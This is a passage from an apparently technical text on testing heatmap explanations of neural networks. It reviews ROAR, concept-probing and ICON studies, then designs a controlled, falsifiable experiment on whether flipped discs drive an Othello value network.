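An occlusion test can damage a network's output merely because the edited input looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this by training a new network on the edited images. Their method is called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a network and make a heatmap for every training and test image.
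2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. A larger drop counts in the heatmap method's favour.

They repeated this for five removal levels from 10% to 90%, three collections of photographs and 18 ways to score pixels, training five networks for each combination. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information for a fairly good classifier.

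By this measure, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did much better than random.

But the new network may use different information from the old one. The value network in the earlier example reads only h8, in games where g7 always matches it, so a correct heatmap ranks h8 first. After we remove h8 and retrain, the new network can read g7 and predict just as well, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score. ROAR can also give a good score to a map that wrongly highlights a8, if a8 helps to predict the winner but the original network ignores it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't evaluate the original network, but say that a drop in accuracy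 makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to it. The a8 example shows that this doesn't always follow, because ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data after the removal.

The edits can also supply new information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If an Othello heatmap always led us to blank out the flipped discs, the gaps would show how many discs the last move had flipped, which the unedited board often doesn't reveal. The discs at either end of a gap would also help the retrained network guess the missing colours.

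Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found another weakness of ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. The ROAR score often improved when they processed a finished heatmap without using the network or the data, even though such processing cannot add information about the network. Across three image collections, blurrier maps tended to score better. Blurring an Othello heatmap across neighbouring squares might also improve its ROAR score, although it would make it harder to tell a flipped disc from the placed disc beside it.

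### Chess networks that never saw a bishop pair

Researchers can also make the right answer known by controlling what a network can learn. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with Stockfish's evaluation network. For each of six concepts, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, they deleted every training position in which the concept occurred and trained a network on the rest. That network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions. They measured the concept's importance by the loss in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength.

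The network that had never seen a position where only one side had a queen lost 31.6 Elo points. The losses for the other concepts were 21.7 for the bishop pair, 11.7 for a pair of rooks, 10.0 for a pair of knights and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. The researchers invented the sixth concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, to be irrelevant, and the loss for it was 1.8 points, less than the margin of error.

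They then trained probes to detect each concept from the network's second-layer activations. If a probe's accuracy indicates how much the network relies on a concept, it should rise and fall with the Elo loss. The table gives the correlations between the two.

| Type of probe | Accuracy in the normal network | Fall in accuracy when training omits the concept | Accuracy above that in an untrained network |
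|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Probe accuracy alone was sometimes a poor guide. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although losing the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much. The fall in accuracy was a better guide. Comparing against the untrained network didn't help.

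But with only six concepts, these correlations are very uncertain. The usual 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and about 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. Pálsson and Björnsson say that more concepts would increase confidence in the result. They also warn that deleting positions may remove other useful concepts that tend to occur with the chosen one.

The study tested probes, not heatmaps, and measured playing strength instead of the value output. Leaving a concept out of training also does not guarantee that the network will ignore it. The network trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, as expected, but the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight. In Othello, every move flips at least one disc, so one could not delete every position with recently flipped discs. One could leave out positions that follow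 moves with many flips, but that would also change the mix of early and late positions.

### A hundred concepts, 85 of them irrelevant

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used far more concepts and generated the images themselves. A program drew small pictures of coloured shapes according to a known causal graph. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the picture. The other 85 had no causal path to it, so they could not affect a network that received only the picture. Sixty of them were nevertheless correlated with a concept that did, 22 were unrelated to everything, and three affected only the label. The researchers trained 90 networks and calculated the true importance of each concept *z* from the effect of setting it:

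$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[H \mid do(z)]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)} .$$

*H* stands for a layer's activations, so this is the share of their variance that comes from changing *z*.

Their method, ICON, looks for combinations of concepts that vary together with the activations. It credits each combination first to the concept with the largest weight, then credits each later concept only with what it adds. They compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and concept activation vectors, which measure how the output changes along a direction associated with a concept. None of these methods produces a heatmap, so the results are only indirect evidence about heatmaps.

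On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, while the best alternatives scored 0.52 and 0.39. When irrelevant concepts had a correlation of 0.6 with a real cause, linear probes gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance as when the correlation was zero. ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much. The error scale favours ICON somewhat because, as Rane and colleagues point out, the scores of probes and concept activation vectors are not shares of variance.

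ICON had no advantage at the final output, a single number, where it scored 0.15 and partial *R*² scored 0.14. Partial *R*² measures how much worse a regression on all the concepts becomes when one of them is left out. An Othello value network also outputs a single number, so this familiar statistic may work just as well as ICON there.

In another test, the researchers took a skin-cancer classifier whose training pictures contained no visible microscope lens. They added a lens to some of the melanoma pictures used to examine it, and to no other pictures. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens, but as the correlation between lens and melanoma grew, the linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total, while ICON's stayed below 1%. A probe for large flips could mislead in the same way if the test positions mostly paired large flips with corner captures.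 ICON might instead wrongly attribute a real effect of the flips to a stronger concept that varies with them. It also relies on observation alone, and Rane and colleagues recommend checking its findings with targeted tests.

### Two Othello networks with different labels

These studies suggest a direct test for flipped-square heatmaps. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. One would train two networks with the same architecture on the same Othello boards, but with different labels:

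$$y_{\text{discs}} = d_m - d_o, \qquad y_{\text{access}} = 5\,(k_m - k_o) + (l_m - l_o) .$$

Here *d* counts discs, *k* counts corners and *l* counts the legal moves a player would have if it were their turn. The subscript *m* stands for the player who has just moved and *o* for the opponent. Counting a corner as five moves is arbitrary, and both labels would need rescaling to a similar range.

Huber and colleagues doubted that tests with known answers could work for agents that learn by playing, because such agents have no fixed data set to alter and don't classify images. A value network trained on labelled boards avoids both problems. Every arrangement of discs can be labelled, even one that legal play cannot produce, so the training set can include boards with flipped discs turned back. The network will then have seen such edits in training.

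Flipped squares should not be expected to be dark for the second network, because flips affect its label by changing which moves are legal, even though the label does not count them. The opening move f5, which involves no corners, is an example. The table gives Black's lead in discs and in legal moves on the four boards that a Shapley calculation needs.

| | Disc lead | Legal moves, Black minus White |
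|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Black disc on f5, e5 still white | 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| f5 empty, e5 turned black | 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| After the move | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Shapley value of the placed disc on f5 | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of the flipped disc on e5 | +2 | +1 |

White could play c5, d6, e3, f4 or g5 if e5 stayed white, but only d6, f4 or f6 if it turns black. The flip therefore helps Black in both columns, and a correct heatmap should highlight e5 for both networks. But the placed disc has a positive score for the first network and a negative one for the second. A map that shows only absolute scores would highlight e5 and the placed disc for both networks.

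The last move of a game gives a sharper contrast if it fills the board. Neither side can then move, whatever the colours of the discs, and no move can flip a corner. Restoring a flipped disc's old colour lowers the first label by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. An occlusion map that makes this change should therefore give all the flipped discs equal scores for the first network and zero for the second. One could also train a network on corners alone. Flipped discs should then score zero throughout the game.

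For every edit, the researcher would record the change in the label, the change in the network's output and the heatmap's score. If the label and the output change differently, the network hasn't learned its label properly. It might use the number of discs as a rough guide to mobility, since the two are related in ordinary games. If the output changes as the label does but the heatmap's score doesn't match, the heatmap is wrong. The edits must match the heatmap method, so a Shapley map needs the average change over all orders of editing the squares, and an occlusion map needs single changes.

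One could then try to tell from the map alone which label a network was trained on, by checking which label's calculated effects the map matches better. Guessing would be right half the time. Training several networks on each label would show whether the result depends on chance in training, and maps from a network with random weights should match neither label consistently.

A method that fails this test would be a poor choice for an ordinary value network, but one that passes could still fail there, because game results also depend on things that neither label counts, such as which discs the opponent can never flip. A third network trained on a known mixture of the labels would be a little more realistic. If the mixture is 30% disc label and 70% the other label, the Shapley values for the opening move, before any rescaling, should be −0.4 for f5 and +1.3 for e5.

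## A test for the claim that flipped squares drive the value

Nobody knows in advance which squares matter to a value network that has learned from game results, so a researcher has to test the claim about flipped squares on the network itself. The claim must first be made more precise, because it could mean that turning back the flipped discs changes the output slightly on some board, or that these discs matter more than others in most positions. No experiment is likely to refute the weaker version, because almost any edit changes a neural network's output at least slightly.

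### Stating the claim so that it can fail

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which criticises research on saliency maps, makes specific, falsifiable hypotheses its most important recommendation. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a network needs a stable unit to act on, predictable effects of acting on it, and clear criteria for failure. For Othello, a suitable claim might be:

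*Take positions from moves 20 to 44 of games outside the training data, each just after a move that flipped at least two discs. Turning all the flipped discs back, with the other squares and the player to move unchanged, changes v by at least 0.05 more on average than recolouring the same number of the mover's other discs.*

As before, *v* is the value output for the player who made the move. The margin of 0.05 is arbitrary. A researcher could base it on the typical gap between the network's best and second-best moves, since a much smaller effect would rarely change which move the program plays. Choosing the margin before seeing the results matters more than its exact value.

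This version counts changes in either direction. A stricter version would predict that *v* falls when the discs are turned back, which would mean that the flips had helped the mover. Both the average size of the change and the signed average are worth reporting, because if flips raise the value by 0.2 in half of the positions and lower it by 0.2 in the rest, the signed average is zero even though the network depends heavily on the flipped discs.

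The test needs the comparison with other discs because a network that receives only the current board has no information about which discs have just flipped. If two games reach the same board through different last moves, with the same player to move, the network returns the same value. Flipped discs can therefore affect the value differently from other discs only because of their colour and position.

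*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) suggests asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. A heatmap with the pre-move board as its baseline is poor at revealing this, because it can highlight only the changed squares, whatever the network has learned. Turning the flipped discs back is a better test, because the output will not change if the network does not use them.

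### Four boards for one move

A move places one disc and flips others, so two yes-or-no choices produce four boards. All four should have the opponent to move, and the network's outputs should all be converted to the mover's side. For the bad move to b2, the hand-made evaluator gives:

| Board | b2 | c3, d4 and e5 | *v* | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | empty | opponent | −0.77 | 0 |
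| Placed disc only | mover | opponent | −1.62 | −0.85 |
| Flips only | empty | mover | −0.63 | +0.14 |
| Both | mover | mover | −1.48 | −0.71 |

The move lowers the value by 0.71, but the flips raise it. Someone who saw the drop and a heatmap with bright flipped discs, without signs on the scores, could easily conclude that the flips lower the value.

This is a factorial design, which researchers first used in agricultural experiments. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define the main effect of a factor as the average outcome with the factor present minus the average outcome with it absent. For the flips, this is the average of two differences:

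$$F_1 = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{placed disc only}), \qquad F_0 = v(\text{flips only}) - v(\text{before}),$$

$$\text{main effect} = \frac{F_1 + F_0}{2}, \qquad \text{interaction} = F_1 - F_0 .$$

In the b2 position, $F_1$ and $F_0$ are both +0.14, so the main effect of the flips is +0.14 and the interaction is zero. The main effect of the placed disc is −0.85. With only two factors, these main effects are also the Shapley values of the two groups. (Dasgupta and colleagues halve the interaction, while *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines it as the full difference, as here.)

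If the output is Black's lead in legal moves, the opening move f5 has an interaction between the placed disc and the flip. The flip does not change the lead without the disc on f5 and raises it by 2 with the disc there, so the flip's main effect is the average, +1, and the interaction is the difference, +2.

A main effect can even be zero when the factor matters. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of AI-generated photographs with and without a set of hand-designed features, on two versions of the training data. Dropping the features raised their accuracy measure by 0.036 on one version and lowered it by about the same amount on the other, so the main effect was about zero.

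$F_1$ should be the main measurement for the claim about flipped discs, because the claim concerns boards that contain the placed disc and $F_1$ compares two such boards. Both boards also have the normal number of discs for the player to move. If nobody has passed, Black always moves with an even number of discs on the board and White with an odd number. A network may have learned to use this pattern, and the "before" and "flips only" boards break it because they give the opponent the turn before a disc has been added.

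### Choosing discs for comparison

Turning back *k* flipped discs reduces the mover's disc lead by 2*k*, so even a network that only counts discs will respond. As a matched control, the researcher also changes *k* of the mover's other discs to the opponent's colour. A network that only counts discs responds equally to both edits, so the difference between its responses is correctly zero.

*AnswerMap* (2026) uses similar reasoning for models that answer questions about pictures. If a map correctly marks the region that a correct answer depended on, deleting that region should change the answer, while deleting a random region of the same size should not.

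In Othello, the controls should match the flipped discs in more than number. No move can flip a corner disc, so the controls should exclude corners. They should also resemble the flipped discs in features such as whether they lie on an edge, next to a corner or beside an empty square. Flipped discs form unbroken lines, so the controls should lie in lines where possible. The anchor disc makes a poor control because it is part of the same move. After Black opens with f5, for example, the only black disc left to use as a control is e4. Some positions, especially early in the game, will have no good match, and the researcher should report how many they excluded.

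The two edits also differ in a way that is harder to remove. Turning back the flipped discs breaks the lines that made the move legal, while recolouring discs elsewhere leaves them intact. The first edit may produce stranger boards, and if the network responds erratically to them, that would look like evidence for the claim. A partial check is to repeat the comparison using only positions where the player who moved last still has at least three discs in an unbroken line after either edit. If the difference in the network's response disappears, the strangeness of the excluded boards probably explains it.

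The result should also hold under more than one replacement rule. Comparing pairs of legal boards that differ in colour at the flipped squares is a better second test than emptying the squares. Activation patching can also test the claim inside the network.

The researcher should turn back the whole group first and then try smaller groups and single discs, because if two discs have the same effect on the value, turning back only one may not change it. The number of inputs can also affect how heatmap methods compare. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations that select part of a text. For the language model GPT-2 on German text, selections covering a tenth of the text had a win rate of 54.5% when based on gradients and 47.2% when based on attention. When the selections covered half of the text, the order reversed, with 42.0% for gradients and 66.6% for attention. Results for moves that flip two discs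 may therefore not apply to moves that flip ten.

Another control is to run the whole procedure on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for interpretability methods in general. If random networks also respond more to flipped discs than to the controls, the difference probably comes from the network's architecture or poor matching.

### A rule for accepting heatmaps

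Kuturin and colleagues used trivial controls to decide whether heatmaps of their image detector counted as explanations. The detector examines photographs in online product reviews, and a platform that rejects a photograph may have to justify its decision. Deleting the regions that a heatmap highlights must lower the detector's score more than deleting those picked by the best control, and the interval for the margin must lie above zero. The three controls were random noise, a blob in the centre and a map of the edges in the picture, none of which depends on the detector.

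The researchers divided each picture into patches, blurred them in order of their heatmap scores, and averaged the fall in the detector's raw score across the stages of blurring. They tested 15 heatmap methods on 200 photographs that AI tools had edited in one area and 60 that were entirely AI-generated. The table shows the advantage of some of these methods, and of the other two controls, over the random control, with 95% intervals.

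| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
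| Centre blob (control) | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map (control) | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

RISE covers random parts of a picture and averages the masks according to the resulting scores, and attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Twelve of the 15 methods beat the random control on edited photographs, and eight did so on generated ones. (Kuturin and colleagues give the totals out of 17 because they include the centre blob and the edge map.)

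Grad-CAM and its two variants showed no advantage on either set. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also found that Grad-CAM did no better than a random order of pixels for two networks that detect manufacturing defects. A bright Grad-CAM map of an Othello position therefore needs testing, although neither result shows that Grad-CAM would fail on an Othello network.

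The comparison was slightly easier to pass than the stated rule. On the edited photographs, the centre blob had a higher estimate than the random control, although the interval for the difference was wide. The two weakest methods that passed beat the random control by 0.045 and 0.051, so they might not beat the blob. RISE and occlusion did much better, but the test may have favoured occlusion because the test and occlusion both use blurring.

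Results can also depend on how one deletes a region. On an earlier version of the detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them changed one method's estimated advantage from −0.76 to +2.36. Both intervals included zero, so the reversal may not be real. With the average colour, the method beat the random control on only 53 of 120 photographs, so a few large effects must have dominated the average. An Othello study should report the average, the median and the share of positions in which the flipped discs had the larger effect.

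Kuturin and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A map could pass by finding some influential regions while missing others. A map can also pass without highlighting what a person would expect. Occlusion passed on both sets of photographs, but its maps matched the edited areas less well than a central blob did.

One control for an Othello heatmap should be a map that highlights only the flipped discs, which can be made without access to the network. If the flipped discs strongly affect the network's output, a heatmap that highlights all of them equally will beat a random choice of discs but add nothing to the control. To be more useful, a heatmap must identify which flipped discs matter most or find other discs that matter more.

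### Positions that are nearly decided

The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the heatmaps beat the random control on them. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of heatmap methods depends on whether the detector responds to the images at all. The same problem can arise when a value network gives one player a near-certain chance of winning.

Suppose a network computes a raw score and then applies tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to +1. If the flipped discs add 0.5 to the raw score, they raise the value by 0.46 when the raw score was 0, but by only 0.02 when it was already 2. The researcher can also measure the raw score, as Kuturin and colleagues did, but that tests a different claim, because the discs have little effect on the final value when the raw score is already 2.

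*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that such compression can reverse results. Its first measure of the effect of deleting parts of an image ranked deepfake detectors in the opposite order to every other metric. The paper switched to a rank correlation between each patch's heatmap score and the effect of removing that patch, which does not depend on the size of the effects. This works for comparing heatmaps, but it cannot establish that an effect exceeds 0.05.

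Another option, from *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), is to compare cases only within groups that have similar outputs before any deletion. In Othello, one could report separate results for positions with *v* near zero, moderately high or low, and close to its limits. The main comparison doesn't need this grouping, because flipped discs and controls from the same board start from the same value, but it is useful for comparing different networks or stages of the game.

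### Counting games instead of positions

Consecutive positions in a game are closely related, which is why AlphaGo's value network overfitted when trained on complete games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. When each training position came from a different game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234, respectively.

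A network that has memorised a position may respond strongly to any change in it, so the test should use games the network never trained on. Many Othello games share the same opening moves, so the researcher should also remove any test position that appeared in training, including rotated and reflected copies. The final test should also exclude any games used to choose the matching rules or the margin.

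Related positions also make results look more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to correct for this when a test of language models has several questions about the same passage. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 on one reading test, but by only 10% on another.

Let $D_i$ be the size of the change in *v* when the flipped discs in position *i* are turned back, minus the average size of the change for its matched controls. For *n* positions, Miller's method for paired comparisons gives the standard error of the average $\bar D$ as

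$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_g \sum_{i \in g}\sum_{j \in g}(D_i-\bar D)(D_j-\bar D)\right)^{1/2},$$

where *g* runs over games. The 95% interval is $\bar D \pm 1.96\,SE$. This formula works best with many games.

Kuturin and colleagues instead used a bootstrap for some of their other results, repeatedly drawing whole scenes at random and recalculating the average. Their 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes. Treating scenes rather than photographs as the units widened the intervals by between 5% and 64%, and one difference was no longer statistically significant. The intervals in the table above don't include this correction, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

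Testing many claims can also produce false positives. On the earlier detector, two of 26 intervals excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. A researcher who tests ten heatmap methods at an overall error rate of 5% would then use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones.

### Two invented networks

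Suppose a researcher tests two Othello value networks on 200 positions, five from each of 40 new games. A heatmap highlights the flipped discs equally strongly for both networks. The required margin is 0.05, and the intervals treat each game as one unit. All the numbers are invented.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in *v* when flips are turned back | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Average change for matched controls | 0.05 | 0.05 |
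| Difference | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Verdict on the claim | fails | passes |

For network A, the interval includes zero and its upper end is well below the required 0.05, so the data count against the claim. Turning the flipped discs back changes the value by 0.06 on average, but recolouring other discs changes it almost as much. A viewer who concludes from the heatmap that the flipped discs are especially important would be misled.

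If the interval for network A had run from −0.01 to 0.08, the result would have been inconclusive, because the interval would have included both zero and differences larger than the margin. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many games.

Treating the 200 positions as independent could have produced a different error. In the extreme case where all five positions from a game have the same difference, it would shrink the interval to about 0.001 to 0.019. The researcher would then conclude that flipped discs matter more than the controls in network A, although the 40 games don't establish this.

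For network B, the entire interval lies above the margin, so the claim passes. The flipped discs have about four times as much effect as the controls. This average doesn't show whether the flips usually help the mover; the researcher needs the signed changes for that. The result also applies only to one trained network on one range of positions. A claim about how such networks generally work would require several training runs.

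### Effects that run through mobility

Network B may respond to flipped discs because flipping them changes which moves are legal. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, which describes tests with a world-class Othello program, gives mobility as an example of a feature correlated with the chance of winning, so a network trained on results could plausibly learn to use mobility.

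If turning back the flipped discs changes the output by changing the number of legal moves (mobility), the flipped discs still drive the value. Mobility is a confounder only if something else, such as the placed disc, changes it and the value changes as a result. Turning back the flips would then have little effect on the output.

The researcher can check for this route by choosing a second set of controls that change both players' numbers of legal moves by the same amounts as turning back the flipped discs does. A program can count these moves exactly. Suppose that in network B, the new controls change *v* by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.21 for the flipped discs. We would then expect most of the flipped discs' apparent advantage from any discs with the same effect on mobility.

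This wouldn't prove that the network calculates mobility, because it might use something related, such as the number of discs beside empty squares. Activation patching could help show which it uses. Even without that evidence, the researcher can distinguish the claim that the flipped discs affect the value from the claim that they affect it more than other discs with the same consequences for legal moves.

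The table lists the main patterns a test could produce. "Controls" means the first set of matched discs unless the row mentions mobility. Each conclusion applies only to the type of position tested.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Turning back the flips and recolouring the controls both leave *v* almost unchanged | The output depends little on these discs, unless effects cancel or the value is near its limit |
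| Both edits change *v* by similar, substantial amounts | Flipped discs matter, but no more than comparable discs; a disc counter would give this result |
| The interval for the difference lies entirely above the margin | The claim passes |
| The interval lies above zero but entirely below the margin | Flipped discs have a slightly larger effect than the controls, but the claim fails |
| The interval includes values on both sides of the margin | Inconclusive; the test needs more games |
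| The placed disc alone produces nearly all of the change in *v*, and turning back the flips has little effect | The placed disc drives the change, even if the flipped squares are bright |
| $F_1$ and $F_0$ differ greatly | The effect of the flips depends on the placed disc; $F_1$ is the relevant figure for the move played |
| Single discs have little effect, but the group has a large one | Some flipped discs can do the same job, so a map made from single edits misses them |
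| Single discs have large effects, but the group has little | Effects cancel, or one edit largely undoes another; smaller groups can show which |
| Flips exceed the ordinary controls but not those with the same change in mobility | Flipped discs drive the value, probably through legal moves or something closely related |
| Flips exceed both sets of controls | Flipped discs also affect the value by a route other than the number of legal moves |
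| The difference disappears on less strange boards or under a second way of changing colours | The claim is not established; the first result may reflect unfamiliar boards |
| Networks with random weights show the same difference | The difference is not evidence of anything the network learned |
| The claim passes, but the heatmap does no better than colouring every flipped disc equally | The flipped discs matter, but the heatmap adds nothing to that simple rule |
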